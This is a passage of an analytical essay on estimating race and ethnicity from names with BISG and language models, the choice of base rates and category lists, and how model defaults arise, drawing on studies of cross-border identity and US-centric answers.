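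The CFPB tested BISG on 190,435 mortgage applicants, of whom 11,073 had reported that they were Hispanic. Adding up the applicants' BISG probabilities of being Hispanic gave 11,516, which is 4% too many. The CFPB also tried a rule that some practitioners use, which counts people as Hispanic only if their probability is at least 80%. This gave 8,314, which is 25% too few. The rule missed 3,843 Hispanic applicants and wrongly included 1,084 others.

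Researchers still use both approaches. *Racial and ethnic disparities in workers' compensation claims rates* adds up probabilities and warns that BISG is not designed to assign a race to individual records. *Trends in medical debt in the United States* assigns each borrower the most probable category. The choice affects estimates of inequality between groups as well as counts of each group.

### Language models as guessers

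If guessing is legitimate, a language model might guess better than BISG, since the model can use first names and unusual surnames. Dasanaike (2026) tested this in January in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*. He gave six models the names and counties of voters in Florida and North Carolina, where voters state their own race when they register, and asked for one category per person.

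The abstract reports accuracy of up to 84.7% for language models and 68.2% for BISG, but these figures come from different samples. The 84.7% comes from a test on 300 Florida voters, on which BISG scored 79.8%. In the fairer comparison, which used 10,000 Florida voters, 2,500 from each of four groups, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 83.8% and BISG 68.2%.

BISG also used less information, because the standard version ignores first names. In October, *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026) added a version of BISG that uses first and middle names. The table shows the percentage of each group that each method labelled correctly in Florida.

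| Voters | Gemini 3 Flash | Standard BISG | BISG with first and middle names |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 88.4 | 86.8 | 91.5 |
| Black | 81.7 | 48.8 | 67.0 |
| Hispanic | 92.3 | 88.8 | 93.1 |
| Asian | 72.8 | 48.5 | 60.4 |
| All, equally weighted | 83.8 | 68.2 | 78.0 |

Giving BISG the extra names removes about 10 points of the original 15.6-point gap. The rest depends partly on who is in the sample. In an electorate that was 60% White, with the other three groups equal in size, the same accuracy for each group would give Gemini a lead of less than two points. A program that labelled everybody White would score 60% in that electorate but only 25% on the balanced sample. Because overall accuracy depends so much on the sample, Gemini's large advantage on Black voters is more meaningful than its overall lead.

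The October study also compared 35 models on 2,000 voters from each of four states. Thirty beat standard BISG in every state. With reasoning at its lowest setting, only Gemini 3.8 Flash also beat the version of BISG with extra names in all four. Newer models were not reliably better, and GPT-6 Luna scored below the much older GPT-4o in every state.

Language models can also guess a person's group in countries that have no tables linking surnames to groups. In the January study, Gemini 3 Flash correctly identified the religious sect of 64.3% of 3,500 Lebanese voters, drawn equally from seven sects. A rerun in October gave 66.5%. Accuracy in the rerun ranged from 97% for Armenian Orthodox voters to 34% for Greek Catholics, whose names resemble those of other Christians.

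India reserves some parliamentary seats for members of Scheduled Castes (historically disadvantaged Dalit communities) and others for Scheduled Tribes (Indigenous communities). Gemini correctly sorted 129 of 130 MPs from these seats into the two categories, although its training text may have included their backgrounds because MPs are public figures. On a task with four caste categories, accuracy was 74% for land records from Bihar, where surnames often indicate caste, and 57% for village council heads in Rajasthan, where they often don't.

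Dasanaike also added up the labels for six countries and compared the totals with the census. Gemini's shares for India's religions were off by an average of only 0.3 percentage points. In Uganda, however, it labelled 24.7% of voters as Baganda, the country's largest ethnic group, compared with 16.5% in the census. In Chile it labelled 4.0% as Mapuche instead of 9.9%, and in Costa Rica 0.2% as Indigenous instead of 2.4%. Dasanaike concludes that models tend to over-predict the largest group where names overlap, as one would expect from the 60/40 example. A model can therefore undercount a country's minorities even when its guess about each voter is reasonable.

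### Whose base rate?

The argument so far assumes that the right base rate is known. For Karen Miller, it could be the racial mix of the world, the United States, Ohio, Ohio's bakery owners or the people whom newspapers choose to profile. The mix differs across these populations, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine which one to use.

The CFPB had this problem with mortgages. About 67% of US adults were White in 2010, but 80% of mortgage applicants were. Hispanic people made up 14% of adults and 7% of applicants. BISG, which used figures for all adults, estimated that 79.7% of the CFPB's sample was White, when the reported share was 82.9%. A base rate from the wrong population can undercount the majority as well as minorities. But BISG's base rate is at least visible, and a researcher who knows it is wrong can replace it. Greengard and Gelman adjusted theirs to registered voters.

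A language model has no table of base rates to inspect, so researchers have to infer them from its answers. *NameBERT* (Ming, Shi and Hu, 2026) provides some evidence in the models' favour. It examines what happens when a model invents a person's name because it can't retrieve the right one. If English names were a strong default, the model should substitute them for Japanese or Indian names it can't retrieve.

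The researchers gave GPT-4o 1,041 questions from SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, whose correct answers were people's names. GPT-4o got about a third right. The researchers sorted the correct names and the invented ones into 12 groups and found largely the same mix in both, so GPT-4o's mistakes did not shift toward English names.

This is good evidence against a crude English default, but the questions contained clues, such as the country where someone won a prize, so they don't show what happens when there are few clues. Matching totals can also hide errors that cancel out, for example if a model replaces English names with Japanese ones as often as the reverse. And GPT-4o's accuracy differed between groups even though the mix of its errors looked balanced.

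The groups came from NameBERT, the researchers' own classifier, which defaults to the majority. The name "Y. Wang" appears in 14 countries in their data, with 56.5% of cases in China. NameBERT labels it Chinese with a confidence of 0.553, almost exactly the true share. Ming and colleagues defend this as appropriate for population-level analysis, which is the reverse of what the 60/40 surname showed. The probability is suitable for estimating a population, but the label would assign every Y. Wang to China, including the 43.5% who are elsewhere in the data.

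Dasanaike's October results are stronger evidence against the idea that models use a sensible base rate. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 mini labelled 73% of the balanced sample correctly. With reasoning set to high, it labelled 91% of the same voters White, and its accuracy fell to 33%. White voters made up a quarter of the sample, so the model must have labelled at least 88% of the Black, Hispanic and Asian voters White. High reasoning also lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna by 12 to 13 points each, largely through the same error, while Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.5 improved slightly.

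A defender could reply that nobody told the models the sample was balanced, and that most voters in these states are White. That would justify labelling ambiguous names White, but not these results, because GPT-5.4 mini had correctly classified most of the same people from the same information. The implicit base rate also changed with a setting that many researchers wouldn't think to report.

Some models also return token probabilities, which might show the base rate more directly. But in Florida, GPT-4o's token probabilities were overconfident, differing from its actual accuracy by an average of 16 percentage points, compared with 10 for BISG.

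### From a total to a person

The rule "choose the most probable group" is best only if every error is equally bad. Among 100 people with the 60/40 surname, labelling everyone White mislabels 40 Black people, and labelling everyone Black mislabels 60 White people. If the first mistake does more than one and a half times as much harm as the second, "Black" is the better label for all 100. Which mistake is worse depends on how the labels are used, not on the probabilities, so a researcher who picks the most probable group without considering that use has assumed that the two mistakes matter equally.

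Suppose a regulator finds that a lender overcharged its Black customers. It can estimate the total harm by giving each customer with this surname a weight of 0.4, without deciding who is Black. But if it sends refunds only to people whose most probable race is Black, none of the 40 Black customers with the surname gets one. Each of them could fairly object that the regulator decided their race from a fact about other people with the same surname. A better estimate of the 60/40 split would not answer that objection. The regulator could avoid guessing each customer's race by asking them directly or by paying everyone with the surname part of a refund.

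The errors also fall repeatedly on the same people. A Black woman with a surname held mostly by White people gets the wrong label from every researcher who applies the same rule to the same information, whereas random errors would tend to even out across the many datasets she appears in.

Guesses are least accurate for small groups whose names and addresses are not distinctive. In the CFPB's sample, the correlation between the BISG probability and people's own reports was at least 0.70 for White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants but only 0.06 for American Indians and Alaska Natives. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* cites a study in which datasets that assigned race by various methods, including estimates of this kind, misclassified over 80% of people who identified as American Indian or Alaska Native. Because this group makes up 0.7% of the US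 population, it is almost never the most probable category for a person without an extremely distinctive surname or an address in a place where many members live. A researcher who chose the most probable category would therefore mislabel nearly all such members, even if the probabilities were all correct.

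## The view that the list of categories is the problem

A tool could give every person the correct label and still produce misleading data, because a dataset can't record anyone under a category missing from its list. On the older US list, for example, "White" is the correct label for a Lebanese American baker. A sociologist who used that list to label 10,000 business owners correctly would be unable to say how many are Middle Eastern, or whether banks turn down Middle Eastern owners more often than other applicants.

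On this view, people who argue about whether "White" is a norm or a sensible guess overlook the problem, because they mostly accept the list of categories and disagree about which entry the model should pick. Accuracy checks don't help much either, since they usually compare a tool's labels with people's answers on a form. If the form uses the same list, a missing category can't show up as an error.

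### Countries and groups as units

In a 2002 article, the sociologist Andreas Wimmer and the anthropologist Nina Glick Schiller distinguished three forms of methodological nationalism. Many social theorists ignored nationalism, even though it had shaped the societies they wrote about. Some researchers assumed that a society is whatever lies inside a state's borders, and collected their data accordingly. Others studied nation-states closely but looked only within one country, so they missed ties that crossed its borders.

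Wimmer and Glick Schiller focused mainly on migration research. If researchers assume that each society fits inside one state, a woman who works in Berlin and supports a household in Ankara looks like an anomaly that needs explaining, while someone who never leaves home seems normal. A spreadsheet with one column for nationality relies on a similar assumption.

Rogers Brubaker made a related argument about ethnic groups in "Ethnicity without Groups", also from 2002. He used "groupism" for the habit of treating ethnic groups as separate, internally uniform units that have interests and act on them. He distinguished a category, a label that people or officials can apply, from a group, whose members recognise one another and can act together. People in the same category may act as a group during a riot but hardly do so a year later. In the Romanian city of Cluj, where Brubaker did fieldwork,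 politicians fought bitterly over Hungarian and Romanian symbols, while most residents seldom thought about daily life in ethnic terms.

Brubaker wants researchers to study how people use ethnic categories instead of assuming that each category corresponds to a group. He doesn't deny that ethnicity matters or propose that researchers stop using ethnic labels. A column of these labels is compatible with his approach, as long as nobody treats 400 rows marked "Hungarian" as evidence of a community of 400 people with a shared outlook.

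### Two official lists

The US government has changed its list of categories many times. According to KFF, census takers decided people's race by observation until the mid-twentieth century. They classified Mexican Americans as White before 1930, gave them a separate category in 1930, and classified them as White again in 1940. A Mexican American woman could therefore have had three different entries in her lifetime, each correct at the time, if we count the Hispanic question that part of the population was asked in 1970.

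US federal agencies have shared a standard for data on race and ethnicity since 1977, and the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026) traces its history. The first version had four races and a separate distinction between Hispanic and non-Hispanic origin. It assigned people of mixed ancestry to the category that best matched how their community saw them. The 1997 revision made people's own answers the preferred source, separated Pacific Islanders from Asians, and let people choose more than one race. The 2024 revision merged the race and Hispanic questions, added a Middle Eastern or North African category, and made collecting more detailed answers the default.

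One reason for merging the census questions on race and ethnicity was that many Latinos had been choosing "Some other race". Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) reports that these answers made the racial data imprecise and anti-discrimination laws harder to enforce. Some researchers worry that the merged question will blur the distinction between race and ethnicity and obscure Afro-Latinos, so the new list may count some people less accurately even if it improves the count for others.

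The 2024 list is official, but much of the government doesn't use it yet. The Office of Management and Budget (2025), the White House agency responsible for the standard, confirmed that the list remained in effect but postponed two deadlines. Agencies now have until 28 September 2029 to change their forms, and a later notice (Office of Management and Budget, 2026) gives them until 28 March 2027 to submit their plans. Some agencies have already switched, but the Census Bureau stopped its plan to update its largest survey in 2027, and its 2026 census test used the questions from 2020. A model told to use "the official US categories" could reasonably use either the 2024 list or the one it replaces.

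In September 2026 the Bureau went further and proposed dropping questions about race and ethnicity from the 2030 census. Its *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) argues that the count should be "colorblind" and that race is immaterial to it. Contreras (2026), in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline*, notes that other federal surveys could still ask, and that the Bureau could obtain racial data from government records. The Bureau had not said whether records would replace people's own answers. If they did, officials would be assigning race to people without asking them, as census takers once did. An outside analysis of 52,424 public comments found that 86% opposed the overall proposal, although commenters are not a representative sample of the public. The comment period closed on 2 November.

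China's list is longer and stricter. In the 1950s the government sorted the population into officially recognised *minzu*, a word usually translated as "nationality" or "ethnic group". There are now 56, including the Han majority. *Knowing Is Not Telling* (Sun, Chen and Jiang, 2026) studies how language models describe communities that live on both sides of China's borders. It points out that the classification fixed names and boundaries that don't always match how people identify across those borders. A neighbouring state may use a different name for the same population or have no equivalent category.

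Chinese official documents record one minzu per person, so the child of a Han father and a Dai mother has to be registered as either Han or Dai. US forms let people tick more than one box, but the categories are much broader. A Hmong woman in Minnesota is "Asian" on the US list, together with Japanese and Pakistani Americans. Her cousin in the Chinese province of Yunnan is "Miao", a category that also includes peoples who don't call themselves Hmong. Both labels are correct, but neither shows that the women are Hmong. The US Census Bureau also publishes separate figures for Hmong Americans, but a dataset that keeps only the broad categories omits them.

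### Converting one list into another

Researchers often use a tool built around one list of categories to fill in another. In *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities*, Barnes, Ellis-Einhorn and colleagues (2026) studied whether minority scholars had less central positions in the network of computer science coauthors. They needed the race of 5,670 professors at US universities and chose categories based on the 2024 US list, with "Asian" split into three. They then tried five tools that infer race or ethnicity from names. The tools' labels didn't match these categories, so the researchers wrote conversion rules by hand. The table shows some of these rules.

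| Tool | Tool's own label | Category after conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnea | Greek | Middle Eastern / North African |
| Ethnea | Israeli | White |
| Ethnea | Caribbean | Latinx |
| EthnicolrWiki | Greater African (Muslim) | Middle Eastern / North African |
| Ethnicseer | no corresponding label | Black |

Ethnicseer has twelve labels, such as English, Korean and Vietnamese, and none of them converts to "Black". It would probably label a Black professor called Smith "English", which fairly describes the surname's origin. The error comes from converting "English" to "White".

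A more accurate version of Ethnicseer would have the same problem. Let $C(s \mid g)$ be the share of people in group $g$ who receive the tool's label $s$. These shares form a confusion matrix, a table showing how often members of each true group receive each label. If $m(s)$ is the category to which the researchers convert $s$, the share of group $g$ that ends up in category $t$ is

$$\Pr(t \mid g) = \sum_{s\,:\,m(s)=t} C(s \mid g).$$

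When $t$ is "Black", there are no labels to add up, so the result is zero for every group. If a faculty were 4% Black, the converted labels could still be 96% accurate overall.

The treatment of Greek and Israeli names is a different kind of problem, because categories existed for both and the researchers had to choose between them. The conversion classes Greek names as Middle Eastern or North African and Israeli names as White. The 2024 US standard, however, gives Israeli as an example of a Middle Eastern or North African identity, and people of Greek origin would normally count as White. Neither "Greek" nor "Israeli" is a race. The conversion also turns EthnicolrWiki's Muslim label, a religious term, into a region, although most of the world's Muslims live outside the Middle East and North Africa.

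As precautions, Barnes and colleagues left Ethnicseer out of their final method and accepted a label from the remaining tools only when its confidence passed a threshold tuned against survey answers. For everyone else, they relied on student assistants' impressions of the professors' photographs. The final labels matched the self-reported race of 92% of the 797 professors who answered the question. This match is strong overall, but it doesn't show how the method, which still used Ethnea, labelled professors with Greek names. And 55 people who answered the survey wrote in a racial identity that wasn't one of the options, most often Jewish.

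Converting specific categories into broad ones also works better than the reverse. A researcher can combine "Lebanese" and "Egyptian" into "Middle Eastern or North African", but nobody can recover the Lebanese respondents from an old file that recorded them only as White. Keeping the original labels next to the converted ones takes almost no effort and lets a later researcher choose different conversion rules.

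*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest labelling project of this kind. The researchers labelled almost 200 million people detected in LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web images that developers use to train image models. They used seven categories: Black, East Asian, Hispanic, Middle Eastern, South Asian, Southeast Asian and White. For each category, they listed related countries and terms, then searched the captions for those words. Three models that can interpret images labelled a sample of the results, and the researchers kept only the cases where all three agreed. They then trained a classifier on these images and used it to label everyone else.

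A country is a poor substitute for a racial category when its population is mixed. A caption that mentions Malaysia might accompany a picture of someone with Malay, Chinese or Indian ancestry. Requiring three models to agree on the picture itself removes many such mismatches, but it also removes people whose appearance doesn't clearly suggest one category. The classifier therefore learned mainly from people who looked typical of their label. The researchers measured its 87.4% accuracy on test pictures they had selected in the same way.

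Two human annotators also labelled 648 pictures as a check on the classifier. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the classifier scored 0.638 against the humans. The humans scored 0.654 against each other, so the classifier agreed with a person about as often as another person would. But none of the seven categories is meant for Native Americans or Pacific Islanders, and that gap doesn't show up in agreement scores when everyone works from the same list.

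Girrbach and colleagues acknowledge that mixing race with ethnicity is inconsistent, but they kept the categories to match earlier datasets. This is a reasonable decision for one project. When many projects do the same, a list can become standard because others have already used it, whether or not it suits the people in the pictures.

### Communities on both sides of a border

Tests of how well language models understand culture often treat countries as the units too. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) examines 20 such tests from the standpoint of anthropology and distinguishes four ideas of culture in them: facts to recall, shared preferences, behaviour that depends on the situation, and stereotypes to avoid. Most of the prominent tests rely on the first two. In one, for instance, models judge etiquette in 75 countries, a format that can hardly capture customs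 that vary within a country or extend across its borders.

AlKhamissi and colleagues identify six faults, including equating nation-states with cultures, overlooking variety within a culture, and treating a single annotator as representative of a whole culture. They recommend involving communities in designing tests and recording disagreement as information. They chose the 20 tests by hand, so their critique explains the faults but does not measure how common they are. It also suggests why high scores on these tests would be poor evidence that a model avoids methodological nationalism. A model could know every Thai and Chinese festival and still fail to mention that people on both sides of a border celebrate the same one.

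Sun and colleagues tested whether models reduce a fluid identity that crosses borders to a fixed one belonging to a single state, a failure they call "identity ossification". They studied nine communities that live in south-western China and at least one other country, including the Dai, Wa, Lisu, Hani (known as Akha in Thailand) and Jingpo (known as Kachin in Myanmar).

For each community, the lead author compiled a reference sheet from published research, covering where its members live, what they call themselves, their migrations, their shared customs and their religion. People with ties to the community or expertise in the region reviewed it. The researchers then wrote eleven open-ended questions per community in English and Chinese. Some were general, such as asking for the history of the Dai people. Others raised the border explicitly, such as asking whether someone can be both Dai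 and Thai.

Each open question had a matching yes-or-no question about the same cross-border fact, and models answered the two separately so that neither answer could influence the other. One model confirmed that the Hani in China and the Akha in Thailand share a culture but denied the connection when asked to describe that culture, so ignorance could not explain the denial.

The main experiment collected 396 open-ended answers from GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet gave each answer 1 to 3 points on each of four criteria: whether it described ties across the border, treated a fluid identity as legitimate, recognised shared origins and customs, and took the community, instead of a state, as its main subject. Totals could range from 4 to 12. An answer could be entirely accurate about China and still score badly if it presented the Chinese part of a community as the whole.

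Nine human annotators, one for each community, checked this scoring. Each had a connection to the community and training in ethnology, and each scored 16 answers, 144 in all. Their agreement with Claude was 0.75 on a measure where 1 means identical scores. This supports the totals well, though the annotators worked from the same reference sheets as Claude.

The headline percentages come from a separate step. Three of the researchers read low-scoring answers and identified five recurring kinds of ossification, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then checked all the answers for them. It found at least one kind in 10.1% of GPT-5.1's English answers and 62.6% of DeepSeek-V3.2's Chinese answers. The other two combinations of model and language together came to 29%. The human annotators did not check Claude's labels, so the percentages are less reliable than the scores.

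The most common problems were describing a community simply as a Chinese minority and mentioning its members abroad only as an afterthought. One DeepSeek answer discussed the Wa at length without mentioning Wa State in Myanmar. Fourteen responses, all from DeepSeek, gave official language about minority policy instead of answering the question. For example, when asked whether a person could be both Jingpo and Wunpawng, a name used across the border, the model wrote about the equality of China's ethnic groups under Communist Party leadership. Models often lean towards American answers when a prompt names no country, but here they defaulted to China's official scheme.

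Sun and colleagues also compared the scores of answers for which the model had passed the yes-or-no question with those for which it had failed. If missing knowledge caused ossification, the answers for which it had passed should have scored clearly higher.

| Models | Average score, fact known | Average score, fact not known | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.50 (316 answers) | 8.35 (80 answers) | 0.696 |
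| GPT-5.1 alone | 8.99 (180) | 8.59 (18) | 0.720 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 alone | 7.84 (136) | 8.29 (62) | 0.224 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, Qwen3.6-Max and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.45 | 8.79 | 0.466 |

A p-value of 0.696 means that if knowledge made no difference, a gap of at least this size would occur by chance about 70% of the time. The last row comes from repeating the experiment with three other models and a different model as judge. The repeat again found no benefit from knowing the fact, and Chinese questions again produced more ossification than English ones in every model.

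These results count against the simple explanation that the models lacked the facts, but they don't show that knowledge has no effect. If the first p-value comes from an ordinary comparison of averages, the data are compatible with anything from a disadvantage of about 0.6 points to an advantage of about 0.9. The yes-or-no answers were also an unreliable measure of knowledge. When the researchers asked each question three times, DeepSeek gave the same answer every time for only 72% of the Chinese questions. Mistakes in sorting known facts from unknown ones would tend to hide a real difference.

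Sun and colleagues list further limits. The web version of Claude that did the main scoring had no fixed version number, which makes the scores hard to reproduce exactly. Answers to the same question were not independent, and the researchers did not correct for running many statistical tests. Human and machine judges might also share assumptions that comparing their judgements would not reveal.

The most important limit on the evidence here about the effect of language is that all nine communities are official minzu, so Chinese has a ready-made administrative category for each. The Chinese questions about the Dai use the category's name, *Daizu*, and even in English "Dai" is China's official term. A user who asks with either term may reasonably want to know about the Dai in China. Asking about the same communities under the names they use in Myanmar or Thailand would show whether the models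 default to China or to whichever state's name for the community appears in the question.

Brubaker's argument raises the harder problem that the scoring, by rewarding answers that make the cross-border community their subject, could replace one fixed unit with another. For example, GPT-5.1 described a festival as specific to the Dulong in China, and the study counted this as ossification because its reference sheet lists the festival as shared with the Rawang in Myanmar. But the people on each side of the border may not agree that it is the same festival. Sun and colleagues found that belonging to a community didn't guarantee familiarity with its ties abroad, which is why they also required training in ethnology. An answer that omits those ties may sometimes reflect how members see themselves. This objection is weaker for an answer that presents the Wa as living only in China, which is misleading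 however the Wa see themselves.

### The case for stable categories

The main objection to this view is that research and anti-discrimination law need categories that stay the same across datasets. Hospital records can be compared with census totals only if both use the same definition of "Black", and the Congressional Research Service says comparability across federal datasets is an explicit aim of the US standard. MALDEF (2026), a Latino civil rights organisation, told the Census Bureau that it depends on reliable census data to investigate complaints and win voting rights cases. The Federation of American Scientists warns in *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) that dropping questions about race and ethnicity would leave health officials with less information.

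The reply is right that removing a category from the data doesn't stop people from discriminating by it, and Brubaker's argument is compatible with this. A category can describe people's lives poorly and still be the right one for measuring discrimination, if those who discriminate use it.

This justifies a particular list for a particular purpose, usually within one country. US voting law is a reason to count Hispanic voters in Texas, but not to sort business owners in São Paulo into US categories, particularly when a researcher can put a Brazilian list in the prompt.

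A stable list is also less valuable when it fits people badly. The "Some other race" problem arose under familiar, comparable questions, and it weakened the enforcement that comparability is supposed to serve. Similar wording doesn't guarantee comparable numbers either. The share of Americans recorded as having two or more races rose from 2.9% in 2010 to 10.2% in 2020. According to Contreras, the Census Bureau attributes a substantial part of that increase to better question design, coding and processing, so it would be a serious mistake to read the whole rise as demographic change.

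A partial solution is to record detailed answers and combine them later. Oregon's health authority, for example, collects data on 42 racial and ethnic groups, which can be combined to match a shorter federal list. The detail can matter a lot because figures for a broad category can hide differences within it. KFF notes that Asian Americans as a whole do as well as or better than White Americans on most measures of health, but some smaller Asian groups have worse outcomes.

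A longer list of categories works best when people describe themselves. A list of 42 groups would divide 1,000 survey respondents into sets of about 24 on average, too few for many comparisons, but each answer would come from the person concerned. A language model reading newspaper articles has a further problem, because an article may make clear that a baker is Asian American without indicating whether she is Hmong or Vietnamese.

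## Where the defaults come from

A model has to choose from the researcher's list of categories even when an article doesn't make clear which one applies to a person. If it labels Karen Miller "White", there are at least four possible reasons. White people may appear most often in the training text. Writers may leave out race when they describe White people, so a person whose race isn't mentioned is usually White. Instruction tuning may reward answers that suit American users. Or the model may have too little information about other groups.

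These explanations lead to different predictions. If frequency is the cause, defaults should follow how often text mentions each group, even where that differs from the group's share of the population, and base models should already show them. If the cause is that writers leave the dominant group unstated, models should be more likely to leave it unstated too than to name it. If tuning is the cause, a base model and its tuned version should have different defaults. If the model lacks knowledge, it should keep making mistakes even after the prompt names the right group or country.

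### How often text mentions a group

The best evidence on frequency comes from models with public training text. *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation* (Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2023) measured how likely ten base models were to complete phrases such as "I live in" with each of 127 countries. GPT-2 gave "I live in Canada" nine times the probability of "I live in Pakistan", although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers.

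Let $p_i$ be a model's probability for country $i$, and $q_i$ the country's share of English speakers. The researchers counted a country as erased if $q_i$ was more than three times $p_i$, and added up the shortfalls over the set $S$ of erased countries:

$$ER = \sum_{i \in S} q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

For GPT-NeoX, the total was 0.46. When the researchers replaced the population shares $q_i$ with each country's share of mentions in the model's training text, the total fell to 0.08. The training text also scored 0.46 against the population shares. GPT-NeoX had therefore reproduced the proportions of its training text quite closely, and countries such as Nigeria and Pakistan were already underrepresented in that text.

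This finding is the most direct support for the frequency explanation, and the way a model completes "I live in" comes close to showing a default nationality. The evidence comes from old models, though, and it is still a correlation because nobody retrained GPT-NeoX on text with different proportions.

A model also has little to write about a group when its training text rarely covers that group. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) studied OLMo-7B, whose training text anyone can search. They gave it the start of a sentence about a neighbour from each of 110 cultures and had it fill in what the neighbour was eating or wearing. They called an item memorised if the training documents tied it distinctively to the neighbour's culture.

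The more documents mentioned a culture, the more memorised foods the model produced for it (a rank correlation of 0.67). Only 45 cultures had any memorised clothing. Generic items such as jeans and chicken appeared in most of the answers, and the model also assigned items from often-mentioned cultures to others, such as kimonos to South Koreans. The model therefore lacks knowledge of some cultures partly because documents mention them less often, so the two explanations overlap.

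Counting words can mislead, though. For *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, Naous and Xu (2025) compiled 58,086 names of people, places, foods and other things associated with Arab or Western culture, in both Arabic and English. They had models pick the names out of short passages. In Arabic, Llama 3.3 70B found 96% of the Western places but only 81% of the Arab ones. It did much better with the Arab places in English translations of the same passages, where it found 98.6% of them and 99.9% of the Western ones.

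More mentions of an Arab name in Arabic text did not always make the model more accurate. Accuracy was highest for names of middling frequency and dropped for those that appeared more than a million times in a large web collection, which Naous and Xu used as a stand-in for the models' undisclosed training text. Many of the most common names are also ordinary words. The name of the dish makloube, for example, also means "flipped", whereas "lasagna" in Arabic letters means only lasagna. Some Arab place names are also everyday words in Persian or Urdu, which use the same script. Accuracy was lowest for names that the model processed as a single token, particularly when the token was also an ordinary word.

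These results concern recognising names, and no model had to assign a nationality. But a model that misses the name of a baker's home town in an Arabic newspaper has less information about her background and may fall back on a default. The result would look like a preference for Western people, even though a quirk of spelling caused it.

### What writers leave out

People don't usually state the obvious. The philosopher Paul Grice described this as a rule of conversation: speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) connects the rule to reporting bias, people's tendency to write about unusual facts more often than usual ones. For example, people are more likely to mention a banana's colour if it is green than if it is yellow.

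Applied to race, this habit separates two things that "frequency" can mean. Suppose that a body of text describes 1,000 bakers, of whom 800 are White and 200 Black, and that writers mention race for 2% of the White bakers and 30% of the Black ones. (All these figures are invented.) The text then contains 16 bakers labelled White and 60 labelled Black. A model that only counted racial labels near the word "baker" would conclude that 79% of bakers are Black. For the bakers without a label, however,

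$$\Pr(\text{White} \mid \text{no label}) = \frac{784}{784 + 140} \approx 0.85.$$

This is higher than the 80% base rate, because the absence of a label is itself evidence.

A model that imitates these writers will show default silence without inferring anything, because it only has to omit the race of White bakers as they did. BLIP's captions, which never mentioned that a person was White, are consistent with this. Default labels are harder to explain, because a model that writes "White" beside Karen Miller must have learned from something else, such as names or published statistics, that unlabelled people are usually White.

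Larger models may be better at this kind of inference. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested models on the typical colours of objects and found that very large ones, such as PaLM and GPT-3, could overcome some of the bias that smaller ones had amplified. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) concludes more cautiously that models overcome reporting bias only to some extent. It also notes that blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals similarly reflect the incomplete information in what sighted people say.

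If race works like colour, larger models could start to state a default race where smaller models leave race unstated. This is speculative, because these studies dealt with objects and events. To test it, researchers would need to count how often writers mention each group's race in a model's training text and compare the counts with the model's labels.

### Questions that leave out the country

In April, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these experiments on defaults, described in *Location Not Found*. Their test set, LocQA, contains 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as "What is the legal drinking age?" and "What is the national emergency phone number?" Annotators translated the questions into 12 languages and found the answers for 49 pairings of a language with a country where people speak it, which gives 2,156 answers. The researchers put the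 questions to 32 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, without naming a country.

Their measure of US bias is the difference between two frequencies:

$$B_{US} = P_{\text{obs}} - P_{\text{exp}}$$

The observed frequency $P_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions for which a model's response includes the US answer. The expected frequency $P_{\text{exp}}$ allows for coincidence, since other countries sometimes share the US answer. For example, LocQA gives 21 as the drinking age in both the US and Indonesia. The researchers calculated the bias for each of the 11 languages other than English and averaged the results. Across all models, responses included the US answer 50% of the time, against an expected 26%, so the average bias was 0.24. It ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

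The average counts any response that mentions the US answer, and these responses differ a good deal in seriousness. In 17.5% of responses, the model gave the correct local answer and added the American one. In 8.7%, it chose an answer that fits the United States and only some of the countries where people speak the language, such as giving a Spanish speaker 911 as the emergency number, which is right in Mexico and wrong in Spain. The US answer replaced the local one entirely in only 6.5% of responses. For example, a French speaker who asked when "the constitution" was signed got the date for the US Constitution.

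The measure also penalises long answers. LocQA includes the United States among the 20 countries for Spanish, so a response that listed the correct answer for all 20 would contain the US answer and count as highly biased.

A second measure compares countries that share a language. It divides a country's share of a model's answers by that country's share of the dataset's answers, so a value of 1 means the two shares are equal. In Spanish, models over-represented the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina, and under-represented Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador.

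Mor-Lan and colleagues' figures suggest a weaker link between speaker numbers and the models' defaults than their term "demographic probability engines" implies. A logarithmic function of the number of speakers explained 41% of the variation between countries ($R^2 = 0.41$), while a straight line explained 14%. Under the logarithmic fit, ten times as many speakers add only 0.19 to a country's score. A model that chose countries in proportion to their speakers would choose one with 100 million speakers 100 times as often as one with a million, but the fitted scores of two such countries differ by just 0.38.

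This counts against the defence that models simply apply population base rates. But part of the flattening comes from the scoring, because an answer that several countries share earns credit for all of them. Population also leaves more than half the variation unexplained. The Democratic Republic of Congo has tens of millions of French speakers, yet models under-represented it and over-represented France. The amount written in and about each country is an obvious candidate to explain the rest.

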